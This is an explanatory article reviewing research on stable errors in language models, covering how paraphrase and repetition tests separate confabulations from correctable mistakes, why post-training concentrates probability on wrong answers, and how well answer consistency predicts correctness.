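The drop from 36% to 4% means that most of the persistent errors were on questions the model would answer with "I don't know" if the prompt allowed it. The original instructions discouraged that, since one told the model to output only the answer. So when the same confident error appears under many wordings, it may be partly due to an instruction they all shared.

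However, a single admission of ignorance was enough to move a question out of the confabulation column, so the table does not show that the models admitted ignorance reliably. To use the invitation as an error detector, a tester would also need to know how often it makes a model withhold answers it would have got right.

One rewording was usually not enough to fix even the correctable errors. For the typical semantic illusion, Gemma answered only 17% of the 30 paraphrases correctly, and Llama 13%. If each paraphrase has an independent 13% chance of producing the right answer, five paraphrases will produce it at least once 50% of the time, and ten will 75% of the time. Even then, wrong answers greatly outnumber the right one, so a tester without an answer key may take it for a mistake.

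The classification became fairly stable at about ten paraphrases. Labels based on ten agreed with those based on all 30 at a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.8, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Adding paraphrases can change an error's label only from confabulation to semantic illusion, because one right answer is enough to make it a semantic illusion. The share of confabulations is therefore an upper limit on the share of errors that no prompt of this kind would correct.

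### Wrong every time, but with different answers

A model can be wrong under every wording of a question and still give a different wrong answer each time. Suppose a person was born in 1928. Asked for the birth year in three different wordings, one model answers 1931, 1934 and 1929, while another answers 1931 all three times. Both models' errors are confabulations under Kim and colleagues' definition. The first model's reframing agreement is 0% and the second's is 100%, so a tester without an answer key would suspect the first and trust the second.

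Kim and colleagues note that responses may vary between wordings and still all be incorrect. The share of errors that would pass a consistency test could therefore be much smaller than the 36%. Some semantic illusions could also pass if the tester happened to choose a few wordings that all produced the same wrong answer.

Answers can also differ in wording without differing in substance. When the researchers changed the sampling settings, Llama gave exactly the same text only 34% of the time, but the classification of its errors agreed 85% of the time. A test that compared exact text would greatly overstate the change in what the model got right or wrong.

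### How much can be repaired?

Kim and colleagues next tested whether 14 published methods for finding and correcting errors work equally well on both types. They gave each method only the original question, without the paraphrases or labels. The seven methods that rely on estimates of the model's uncertainty missed about a third of the errors of each type. Of the errors they detected, they corrected 29.5% of the semantic illusions but only 3.9% of the confabulations.

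Adding the instruction that let the model answer "I don't know" made the remaining confabulations harder to detect. On average, the uncertainty-based methods now missed half of them, compared with 36% of the semantic illusions. These averages are only a rough guide because results varied widely between methods.

The gap in repair may follow partly from the definitions, because a confabulation is an error that persists under every tested prompt. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods were not given the other prompts, and that the gap also appears for methods that don't use paraphrases. This answers part of the objection, but the model sometimes answers semantic-illusion questions correctly, so any method that makes it answer again has a better chance on them. Methods that supply outside information provide stronger evidence, because they don't depend on the model already having the answer.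 They repaired about 20% of confabulations, more than the other methods did, but they too repaired a larger share of semantic illusions.

Researchers often skip this check. Kim and colleagues reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that 41 reported what happened to errors when the prompt changed. The other 50 either did not test this or the question did not apply to them. A team that adds a search tool as soon as it finds a wrong answer may be using the tool to fix an error that a different prompt would have corrected.

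### Humanity's First Exam

Results from small models on trivia questions may not apply to the best current systems. Kelly and colleagues' exam combines rewording with repetition and tests leading models. Each of its 136 question families has a seed question and three variants. The variants change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). To pass a family on the strict measure, family pass^4, a model has to answer all four prompts correctly on four attempts each, for a total of 16 correct answers.

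The exam has an answer key, so it measures whether a model is consistently correct. A model that gave the same wrong answer to every prompt in a family would score zero on that family, even though its reframing agreement could be perfect. The five best models average 85.8% on the strict measure, which is far from typical of the 18 models. Faisal reports 73.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 18.6% for the weakest model.

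The strict scores also show that errors cluster, meaning that a model that gets one answer wrong is much more likely than usual to get another wrong in the same family. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, answered 97.8% of prompts correctly on a single try. If its errors were independent, it would get all 16 answers right in about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶), but it did so in 92.4%. With 2.2% of answers wrong, the average family has 0.35 errors in 16 answers. Only 7.6% of families contain any errors, so those families average between four and five each. A single prompt may be failing repeatedly, or several variants may be failing together.

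Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, counts 79 families with images and 57 with text only. If a model misreads a picture, rewording the question may not help, which is a good reason to change the picture's objects and layout too.

The researchers started by collecting mistakes that people had shared widely on social media. They kept a seed prompt only if some model had failed it and the failure would look absurd from such a capable system. Faisal reports that human raters also made mistakes, averaging 90.8% on a single attempt, even though a seed question stayed in the exam only if at least three of the four raters answered it correctly.

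### When a paraphrase changes the question

A reframing test can give a misleading result if its paraphrases change the question's meaning. "Who discovered America?" and "Who was the first European to reach America?" look similar, but a model could reasonably answer Columbus to the first and Leif Erikson to the second. Counting this as a disagreement would make the model look less consistent than it is. Changing the numbers in a question can cause a similar problem, because counting the pencils in 47 boxes of 68 takes harder multiplication than counting them in 4 boxes of 6. A model that gets only the harder version wrong may understand both equally well.

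A paraphrase can also reveal the answer. "Which planned city is the capital of Australia?" rules out Sydney, so a model that corrects itself may have used the hint. The reworded car-wash question in the table gives a milder hint, because mentioning that the purpose of the trip is to get the car cleaned draws attention to the car.

Kim and colleagues used AI to generate their paraphrases, then checked that the meaning was the same and that none contained a hint. They also measured how each paraphrase V changed the probability that a model assigned to the right answer A, compared with the original question Q:

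ΔI = log P(A | V) − log P(A | Q)

If a paraphrase doubles the probability of the right answer, ΔI is log 2 (about 0.69 with natural logarithms), and if the probability doesn't change, ΔI is 0. The values were centred near zero for both semantic illusions and confabulations, so the paraphrases did not systematically reveal the answers.

A few paraphrases could still contain hints while others make the right answer less likely, which would leave the centre near zero. Since one right answer is enough to classify an error as a semantic illusion, a single hint among 30 paraphrases could change the label. However, a rise in the right answer's probability doesn't prove that a paraphrase contains a hint, because clearer wording could have the same effect without adding information.

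Paraphrases can also be too similar, which is harder to notice. If they only replace "What is" with "Which is", the model may treat the prompts almost identically. Reframing agreement will then be high, but it will measure little more than repeat agreement does. A tester can check for this by including some wordings that differ widely in structure and seeing whether agreement falls when only those are compared.

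## Why does a model repeat a wrong answer?

To repeat a wrong answer consistently, a model must give it so much probability that the right answer and other alternatives almost never appear. Common falsehoods, missing facts, faulty methods and misread questions can all make a wrong answer the most likely one. Later stages of training often concentrate probability on that answer.

Tan and colleagues say that the causes of stable errors still need investigation. They suggest misconceptions in the training text and biases from supervised training as possible causes, and call for controlled experiments. Researchers have now run some by planting misleading patterns in training text, changing prompts, and comparing models before and after each stage of training. The evidence for the other causes comes mostly from the kinds of questions that models get wrong.

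### False beliefs in the training text

A language model first learns to predict text from the web and other sources, a stage called pretraining. If people often write something false, a model that predicts their text well will give the falsehood a high probability. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) called false answers learned this way *imitative falsehoods*. They wrote 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a misconception. One question was what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, and OpenAI's GPT-3 replied that you may develop arthritis.

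The best model gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models generally did worse. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 said only that you smash a mirror, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. This would be expected if larger models learn their training text more closely, including its superstitions.

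A second family of models showed the same trend, although it played no part in selecting the questions. This matters because Lin and colleagues had tested 437 of the questions on the largest GPT-3 and kept only those it didn't consistently get right, which could have made that model look worse. When the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better. Paraphrasing the original questions barely changed the scores. The errors therefore seem to come from the subject matter, not from odd wording. Nobody varied the training text, so its link to the errors is still an inference, though a well-supported one.

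These models are now several generations old. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* notes that later stages of training reduce common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Famous myths probably now cause fewer stable errors than widely repeated mistakes that no developer has thought to correct.

### Facts too rare to learn

Some facts appear in the training text once or never, and a model cannot work them out from the rest of the text. For example, knowing a person's name does not help a model predict their birthday. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proves that a model with ordinary pretraining will make errors on such facts, even if every sentence in the training text is true.

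The proof turns the model into a judge of statements. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold, and its test consists half of true statements and half of random false ones. If the judge often fails, the model must often generate falsehoods:

error rate ≥ 2 × (judge's failure rate) − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid replies to a question and E is the number of wrong ones. A birthday question has two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so V/E is about 0.005. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the training text at the threshold. Ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero. For birthdays missing from the text, the judge can't separate the true date from the false ones, so its failure rate is high, which means the model's error rate is high too.

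The proof estimates how many facts are missing using a method from Alan Turing. The share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors on facts that appear repeatedly or follow rules, such as arithmetic facts.

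A model could still answer "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for that answer. On those nine, even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right has a higher expected score.

The theorem limits how often a model is right, but it doesn't limit how often the model repeats the same answer. In three attempts to give a computer scientist's birthday, the model produced three different dates, so its error was unstable. A wrong guess becomes stable only if something in the question favours it over other answers.

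In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) planted clues of this kind. They invented 20,000 people, each with a birth city, an employer and four other attributes, and trained small models on descriptions of some of them. They linked surnames to particular attribute values, so that a person had the value linked to their surname with probability ρ and a random value otherwise.

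Suppose ρ is 0.9 and there are 100 cities. A model that has learned the pattern but has no information about a particular person should name the surname's city about 90% of the time and each other city about 0.1% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, it names the surname's city more than 99.9% of the time. That answer is right for about nine people in ten, and for the others the model gives the same wrong city in almost every sample. If ρ were 0, a model with no information about the person would spread its answers over all 100 cities.

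As Wang and colleagues raised ρ, methods that use a model's token probabilities or internal state to detect errors got steadily worse. Training the models to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also became less effective, at every model size up to a billion parameters. Since the researchers controlled ρ directly, this is good evidence that raising it caused both declines.

Their evidence on repetition itself is weaker. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5 and three other models short factual questions ten times each. The models repeated their answers more consistently when the people and things named in the question and the answer often appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. But appearing together often also makes a true answer easier to learn, and here the researchers could only observe the association.

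### A faulty procedure

Suppose a child learning subtraction always takes the smaller digit in a column from the larger. For 42 − 17, the child takes 2 from 7 and 1 from 4 and writes 35, when the answer is 25. For 85 − 31, the method gives 54, which is right. The child follows the wrong procedure without making mistakes in it, so they will write 35 again if asked for 42 − 17 again.

In *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, Brown and Burton (1978) built a system to explain why a student makes a mistake, which a teacher's mark doesn't do. They called the faulty steps "bugs". Brown and VanLehn report that two programs, BUGGY and DEBUGGY, analysed the work of thousands of students and produced an extensive catalogue of subtraction bugs. But Orey and Burton (1992), in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, note that programs of this type could not diagnose about half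 of the children they analysed.

Letter counting may be a similar case for language models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. The correct answer is 1. The model receives the word as chunks such as D, EEP, SEE and K, not as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason in writing before it answers, spells the word out and counts correctly.

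The explanation is plausible, but it is inferred from the two models' answers. A researcher who suspects a bug in a child's arithmetic can check by predicting the child's wrong answers to new sums. Nobody in this example identified the procedure DeepSeek-V3 follows. Its answers also alternated between two values, so repeating the question would have exposed the problem.

### A question misread the same way every time

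Every sample starts from the same prompt. If the prompt leads the model to treat the question as a more familiar one, random sampling only changes how it answers the wrong question. Most of the failed car-wash replies treated the problem as one of distance, and new samples gave new reasons for walking.

*Inverse Scaling* (2023), which collects tasks that larger models do worse on, calls this type of cause a "strong prior", meaning that the model follows a familiar pattern even though the prompt overrides it. The paper cites an experiment in which researchers swapped two built-in functions in the programming language Python and had models continue code under the new meanings. Larger models made more errors. This is fairly direct evidence for this cause because the researchers deliberately changed the meaning of familiar words.

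The car-wash results also point to the prompt as a cause. A step-by-step instruction made Claude Sonnet 4.6 reliably right, but the same instruction mostly failed inside a longer prompt. The model could work out that the car had to be at the car wash, but the surrounding text affected whether it did.

A false premise in the question can also lead a model to repeat a wrong answer. One question in *TruthfulQA* asks what rules all artificial intelligences currently follow, and GPT-3 answered with the Three Laws of Robotics, which come from Isaac Asimov's fiction. No set of rules is followed by all AIs, so any answer that accepts the premise is wrong. Most paraphrases would keep the premise, so the model's answers could agree as often across paraphrases as across repeats of the same question. The cause is uncertain in this example, because GPT-3 may have just repeated a common association between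 AI and Asimov.

### How later training concentrates the answers

After pretraining, developers train the model further so that it answers questions instead of just continuing text. This *post-training* often starts with supervised fine-tuning on examples of good replies. Developers may then use direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes pairs of replies and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Some also add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers to problems such as sums and rewards the right ones.

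Pretrained models are often well *calibrated*, meaning that when they give answers a probability of 70%, about 70% of those answers are right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reproduces OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how post-training affects wrong answers by comparing five pretrained models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. The models were small (7 to 14 billion parameters) and came from the Mistral, Qwen and Llama families. Each model answered each question once, at a temperature of 0. The researchers called a wrong answer a high-confidence error if the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave its tokens was at least 95%.

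The pretrained models each made between 38 and 104 such high-confidence errors, and the post-trained versions each made between 560 and 2,061. High-confidence right answers also became more common, but by less. For Mistral-7B, about 4% of the high-confidence answers were wrong before post-training and about 25% were wrong afterwards.

To see which stage was responsible, Huang and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose developers had published the model after every stage:

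| Stage | Right with high confidence | Wrong with high confidence | Entropy of first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6.5% | 0.3% | 3.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.2% | 2.8 |
| DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 2.2 |
| Verifiable rewards | 24.6% | 3.8% | 1.9 |

The percentages are shares of all the questions. Entropy falls at every stage, which means that the probabilities for the first token of the answer become more concentrated.

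For DPO, the paper offers a mechanism. Let Δ be how far training has widened the gap in log probability between the preferred reply and the other one. DPO minimises

loss = −ln σ(βΔ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

and β is a positive constant. A wider gap always lowers the loss, so no gap is wide enough to satisfy it, although the pressure weakens as the gap grows. If the model doesn't know the fact in question, it can still lower the loss by making its probabilities more extreme. The effect resembles a permanent cut in temperature.

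Huang and colleagues tested this by capping the gap. After eight passes through the preference data, Mistral-7B made 2,409 high-confidence errors with standard DPO and 1,559 with the cap. For Qwen3-8B, the gap did not grow uncontrollably under standard DPO and the cap made little difference, so the mechanism does not affect every model equally.

The comparison before and after training is strong evidence that post-training causes the increase, but some details are less certain. The paper attributes most of the increase to changes in the models' parameters and only a minor part to the chat format they use after post-training. Its own counts support this only for Mistral-7B, and barely. Without the chat format, about half of Mistral's increase remained, but only a third of Qwen's and a seventh of Llama's. The paper's tables also conflict on whether post-training made the models more or less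 accurate. Both sets of results show a large rise in high-confidence errors, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact multiples.

Many of these errors recur when the model answers the same question again. Huang and colleagues drew ten new answers to each affected question at a temperature of 0.7, and 68.4% of the errors persisted. In a closer test at the same temperature, 68.4% of errors persisted for Mistral-7B and 72.3% for Qwen3-8B. At a temperature of 1, these rates fell to 44.1% and 49.5%, but the right answer still appeared in only about one sample in nine.

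The researchers then checked whether agreement among ten samples could separate wrong answers from right ones when the model was equally confident in both. The AUROC was 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen3-8B, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Part of the reason is that the test included only answers with a probability of 95% or more, so agreement could vary little. A detector that measured the small spread remaining in the token probabilities did better, at 0.686 and 0.732.

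### Errors on questions the model can answer

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where a model repeats a wrong answer even though it knows the right one. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly at a temperature of 0 and in five further samples. They then put a short introduction before each question. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, which contains deliberate spelling mistakes, two students named Alice and Bob prepare for a hard test. When the model now answered incorrectly, the researchers measured its certainty by token probabilities and by semantic entropy over ten samples.

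The models had 7 to 27 billion parameters. Between 10% and 40% of the new errors, depending on the model and the measure of certainty, scored above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Errors from post-trained models tended to have higher certainty. In one test, about a fifth of the pretrained Mistral-7B's errors had a probability of at least 50%, while about a fifth of the post-trained version's errors had a probability of at least 90%.

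High-certainty errors are uncommon. The pretrained Mistral-7B had answered about 19,600 trivia questions correctly. With the child's introduction, it got 691 of them wrong, and less than 1% of the questions produced a high-certainty error. But these errors fall on the same questions more often than chance would predict. Of all the questions that produced a high-certainty error under either introduction, 28% did so under both, compared with 5% for randomly chosen sets of errors.

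If a test repeated the question with its introduction, many of these errors would look like firm beliefs, but the model answers correctly every time without the introduction. Many of Kim and colleagues' semantic illusions also persist when the prompt is repeated but not when it is changed. The Alice and Bob story says that Bob only needs to pass, so a model may answer wrongly because a mediocre student plausibly would. The child's introduction gives no such hint, yet it produced the same kind of error.

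Larger models also fail to produce facts they have stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the text of Wikipedia articles up to a fact and checked whether they could supply it by completing the sentence or answering a question placed after the text. By this test, GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of 2,150 facts. The researchers then asked about each fact in four ways, without the article, and required most of the answers to each question to be right. The models failed on 26% to 34% of the facts when they had to answer at once, and on 11% to 12% when they could reason first.

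Models also stored more rare facts than they could recall directly. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-read articles, but could directly recall only 63% of those stored facts, compared with 85% for the most-read articles. Calderon and colleagues scored answers only as right or wrong, so their results don't show how many of the failures were the same wrong answer repeated. But they do show that a wrong answer from a leading model is weak evidence that the model hasn't stored the fact, and that letting the model reason may recover an answer that sampling more direct answers would not.

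### When the answer key is wrong

Sometimes a model repeats an answer because the answer is right and the answer key is wrong or incomplete. Simhi and colleagues list six examples of high-certainty errors, and in at least two of them the model's answer is defensible. One question asks for the measure of the number of different species in an area. The expected answer was "biodiversity", but the model answered "species richness", which is the usual technical term. Another asks who played the mother in *Lost in Space*. The expected answer was June Lockhart, from the 1960s series, but the model answered Molly Parker, from the 2018 remake.

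People can disagree with even a careful answer key. Lin and colleagues had an outside researcher choose between a true and a false answer to each of 100 of their questions, and the researcher disagreed with them on seven. They suspect that some of the disagreements were the researcher's mistakes.

A few mistakes in the answer key can account for a large share of the apparent stable errors. Suppose the key is wrong on ten of a test's 1,000 questions. A good model gives the true answer to those ten every time, and also makes 40 real stable errors. The tester counts 50 stable errors, but a fifth of them are mistakes in the key. As models improve, they make fewer real errors while the ten mistakes in the key remain, so the key's share of the count grows.

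Huang and colleagues had two annotators check 500 high-confidence errors from their study, and the annotators confirmed 493 as false. The other seven included "Woodstock" as Winston Churchill's birthplace, for which the official answer was Blenheim Palace, next to the town. The annotators worked from the official answers, and their categories covered missing aliases, imprecise places and errors in extracting the answer, but not official answers that were themselves false. The audit therefore probably gives a minimum for the number of mislabelled answers.

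## How often are consistent answers wrong?

An answer is stable if it passes the tester's chosen consistency test, such as ten matching answers out of ten. To estimate how likely a stable answer is to be wrong, the tester needs three numbers: the model's accuracy on questions of this kind (a), the share of its right answers that are stable (r) and the share of its wrong answers that are stable (w).

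Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with 80% accuracy, and 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones are stable. That makes 720 stable right answers and 60 stable wrong ones, so 92% of the stable answers are right. Now suppose the questions are harder and the model gets only 20% right, with the same stability rates. That makes 180 stable right answers and 240 stable wrong ones, so only 43% of the stable answers are right.

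The general formula is Bayes' rule:

P(right | stable) = a·r / (a·r + (1 − a)·w)

The test's contribution is easier to see when the chances are written as odds. A stable result multiplies the odds that the answer is right by r/w, which in this example is 3 for both the easier and the harder questions. On the easier questions, the odds rise from 4:1 to 12:1. On the harder ones, they start lower and rise from 1:4 to 3:4, so the answer is still more likely to be wrong than right.

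### When almost every answer is stable

If r and w both approach 100%, their ratio approaches 1 and a stable result adds almost no evidence that the answer is right. With r at 99% and w at 95%, a stable answer from the 80% accurate model is right 81% of the time. A disagreement would still be worth noticing, since 10 of the 18 unstable answers in 1,000 would be wrong, but the other 190 wrong answers would pass the test. Lowering the temperature pushes both r and w towards 100%.

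In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of statistics on how active various genes were under different conditions, and asked them to select genes by stated rules. Each model answered each prompt ten times. The reference lists came from DESeq2, a standard statistics program. To compare two lists, Riasat divided the number of genes in both by the number in at least one, so identical lists score 1 and lists with nothing in common score 0.

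In one task, the models had to choose the top 20 genes among borderline cases. All three repeated their own lists perfectly, scoring 1.00, so consistency could not be used to tell which list was correct. Compared with the reference, Gemini also scored 1.00, GPT-5.2 scored 0.14 (about five genes in common, if both lists had 20) and Claude scored 0.00.

A rewording test would also have been misleading. Riasat compared two versions of a prompt, one stressing statistical significance and the other the size of the effect. Claude's lists matched perfectly across the two, while GPT-5.2's scored 0.74 and Gemini's only 0.08. The two prompts differ slightly in meaning, so some of Gemini's change may have been appropriate. Even so, Claude looked the most dependable on this test, although it had matched none of the reference genes in the other tasks.

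In another task, Claude returned 20 gene names per run that were not in the table, and such names recurred from run to run. Looking each name up in the table would have caught them. Claude also scored zero on the simplest task, listing the genes below a cut-off in one column, while the other two models scored 1.00. That zero may mean that Claude was not working from the table at all, in which case these results are a poor guide to its statistical ability. The study also used only one dataset.

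### Consistency and correctness on average

Most consistency tests assume that right answers resemble one another more than wrong ones do. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues tested this on eight datasets in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025). The tasks were answering questions, summarising news articles and translating questions into database queries. For each item they drew 30 replies, five at each of six temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5, and measured how many words each pair of replies shared. On all eight, right replies were on average more similar to the other replies than wrong ones were.

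The researchers then used a reply's average similarity to the others as a confidence score. On the three datasets they tried, this score separated right replies from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.85, depending on the dataset and the type of average. Using the model's token probabilities as the score instead gave an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.75.

The scoring method accounts for part of this result. For questions and summaries, a reply counted as right if its wording overlapped enough with a reference text, and replies that all resemble one text tend to resemble each other. Database queries avoid this problem because they were scored on whether they returned the right data. The pattern also held for these queries, though the AUROC was at the low end, at 0.74 to 0.76. The pattern was weaker on two of the three database sets for a model fine-tuned on such queries, perhaps because its wrong queries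 varied less. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

Newer models show a similar association. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B answer 200 questions ten times each. The models worked as agents, searching for documents and opening them before answering. Mehta called a task consistent if the ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, so "consistent" here describes how the models acted more than what they answered. The models were right on 82% to 87% of consistent tasks, and on 41% to 65% of tasks with four or more sequences.

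Mehta also compared the answers directly and accepted one only if three runs agreed. This raised GPT-5's accuracy from 79.6% to 88.1% but left 45% of the questions unanswered. Those figures imply that about 61% of GPT-5's right answers and 32% of its wrong ones passed the test, a ratio of 1.9. For Gemini 3 Pro, about 66% of right answers and 62% of wrong ones passed, and accuracy rose only from 72.2% to 73.4%. Yet Gemini had the widest accuracy gap of the four models when Mehta sorted tasks by action sequences. Its wrong answers tended to agree even though it had reached them by different routes, so comparing only the answers would have missed most of the warning signs.

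### Stability rates on hard questions

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) gives the numbers for the same calculation on much harder questions. In a graduate course, 53 people used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 or its smaller versions, mini and nano, to generate 50 answers to each of their assigned questions, 265,000 answers in total. Half of the results are for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

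Ding treated agreement as high if at least 80% of the 50 answers matched, and the table uses the same threshold for stability. The two middle columns are approximate because they are calculated from Ding's rounded results.

| Model on GPQA Diamond | Most common answer is right | Right answers that are stable | Wrong answers that are stable | Stable answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 63% | 42% | 50% |
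| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 76% | 47% | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 58% | 73% | 39% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 83% | 71% | 52% |

GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of these models, with high agreement in 77% of its results, but 48% of those answers were wrong. High agreement raised the chance that its answer was right by only four points, from 48% to 52%. For mini with step-by-step reasoning, the gain was 14 points.

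The participants had not recorded which version of each model they used, so Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with known versions. GPT-4.1 reached high agreement on 81% of them and mini on 63%, and both were right on 48%. Ding also ran a small check on Anthropic's models, using ten answers per question. Claude Opus 4.7 reached high agreement on 88% of the same 48 questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was slightly more accurate overall, and 20% of its high-agreement answers were wrong.

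Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1's most common choice had the same content across orders on only 56% of the questions, and mini's on 35%. Reordering would have exposed some of the errors that repetition missed. But on 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who asked, even though they had written their own prompts. A minority of those questions seem to be ambiguous or to have the wrong answer in the key, so the true rate is somewhat lower.

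Agreement predicted correctness better on the other half of the data, which came from a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The rank correlation between agreement and correctness was 0.31 to 0.59 on these questions, compared with 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA, where each question has only four options and wrong answers can easily coincide. Ding's main study did not include models trained to reason at length before answering, so its error rates may not apply to them.

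### How difficulty affects the result

The accuracy used in Bayes' rule must be measured on questions like the one being tested. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, sampled the small model Qwen3-8B eight times on each question in four medical benchmarks. When all eight answers agreed, they were wrong 13.4%, 17.7% and 22.3% of the time on three of the benchmarks. On the fourth, an expert-level exam where the model did little better than guessing overall, unanimous answers were wrong 79.0% of the time. A hospital that applied the error rate from the first benchmark to specialist cases would greatly underestimate how often unanimous answers are wrong. The researchers also looked for a single cut-off that would guarantee a limit on the error rate across two of the benchmarks combined. They found none for any limit they tried, which they attribute to unanimous answers having different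 error rates on the two benchmarks.

Difficulty also affects stability itself. Models tend to be both more accurate and more consistent on easy questions. That makes difficulty a *confounder*, a third factor that influences two things and so makes them rise and fall together. It can create a link between consistency and correctness even if consistency reveals nothing about any particular answer. In this invented example, a model answers 500 easy and 500 hard questions:

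| | Stable answers | Of which right | Unstable answers | Of which right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 450 | 405 (90%) | 50 | 45 (90%) |
| Hard | 200 | 60 (30%) | 300 | 90 (30%) |
| All | 650 | 465 (72%) | 350 | 135 (39%) |

In both the easy row and the hard row, stable answers are as likely to be right as unstable ones. In the combined row, stable answers are right almost twice as often because most of them are answers to easy questions. The combined figures are useful to a tester who faces the same mixture and can't tell which questions are hard, but useless to someone who sends the model only the hard ones.

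Difficulty seems to explain much, but not all, of the link between consistency and accuracy. Mehta sorted the 200 questions by the four models' average accuracy. On the easy questions, accuracy was higher on consistent tasks by 17 points for Gemini, 11 for Llama and 7 for GPT-5. Claude showed no difference, as it got nearly all of them right either way. After a statistical control for difficulty, the association was clear for Gemini, weak for GPT-5 and Llama, and absent for Claude.

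On the 36 hard questions, the models were consistent in 61 cases (one case is one model on one question), and the automatic scoring marked 52 of them wrong. The one person who checked the results judged about 30% of those 52 to be correct. For example, the scoring had rejected "Pasek and Paul" because the answer key had "Pasek & Paul". That leaves roughly 36 wrong answers in the 61 consistent cases, or about 60%.

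The choice of questions also guaranteed a high error rate, since a question counted as hard only if the four models averaged below 40% on it. A better comparison is between consistent and inconsistent results on the same hard questions. Under the original scoring, the consistent results were less accurate for three of the four models. With a more lenient rule for matching answers, they were more accurate for all four, by 9 to 16 points. So consistency was still somewhat informative about correctness on hard questions, although a consistent answer was more likely to be wrong than right.

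Comparing answers to the same question removes the effect of question difficulty. Bahuguna (2026) did this in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, using 64 answers from the small model Qwen2.5-7B to each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions. For each answer, Bahuguna used token probabilities to measure how strongly the model preferred the letter it chose over the next most likely one. Across the benchmark, right answers showed a very strong preference about 6 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Among answers to the same question, there was no detectable difference. The model's confidence therefore helped somewhat to predict which questions it could answer, but not which of its answers to a question was right.

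Agreement was a poor guide to correctness in the same study. On the questions where Qwen agreed with itself most, its most common answer was right 52.5% of the time. Llama 3 8B was right on only 28.6% of its highest-agreement questions, a lower rate than on the questions where it agreed with itself least. Its r/w was therefore below 1, and high agreement was a mild reason to doubt its answer. However, few questions reached Llama's highest level of agreement (21 of the 151 in the main test set), and Bahuguna does not explain the reversal.

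An average accuracy can also hide how common wrong agreement is. Suppose a model had a 48% chance of answering each GPQA question correctly and spread its errors evenly over the other three options, at about 17% each. The right answer would then be the most common of 50 samples nearly every time. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a simulation like this for Ding's results in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*. If every question had the same difficulty, GPT-4.1's most common answer should have been wrong in 0.6% of cases, but it was wrong in 52%. When the researchers gave each question its own accuracy, the prediction rose to 46%. GPT-4.1 gets some questions right in almost every sample and others wrong in almost every sample, rather than getting each one right about half the time.

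Zhang and colleagues then also let the simulated preferences among wrong options vary by question, estimating them from other people's samples of that question. This reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement among answers in the GPQA results where the most common answer was wrong. A model's tendency to favour a particular wrong option on a particular question is therefore enough to explain most of that agreement. On the mathematics problems, the simulation reproduced only 59% to 78%, partly because the favoured wrong answer seemed to change from one person's run to another's.

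### Stable errors in larger models

Tan and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer unstable errors on science and trivia questions, but the number of stable errors (the same wrong answer 16 times out of 16) stayed about the same or rose slightly. They tested nine models from 2024, five from the Qwen2.5 family with 3 to 72 billion parameters and four from the Llama 3 family with 1 to 70 billion.

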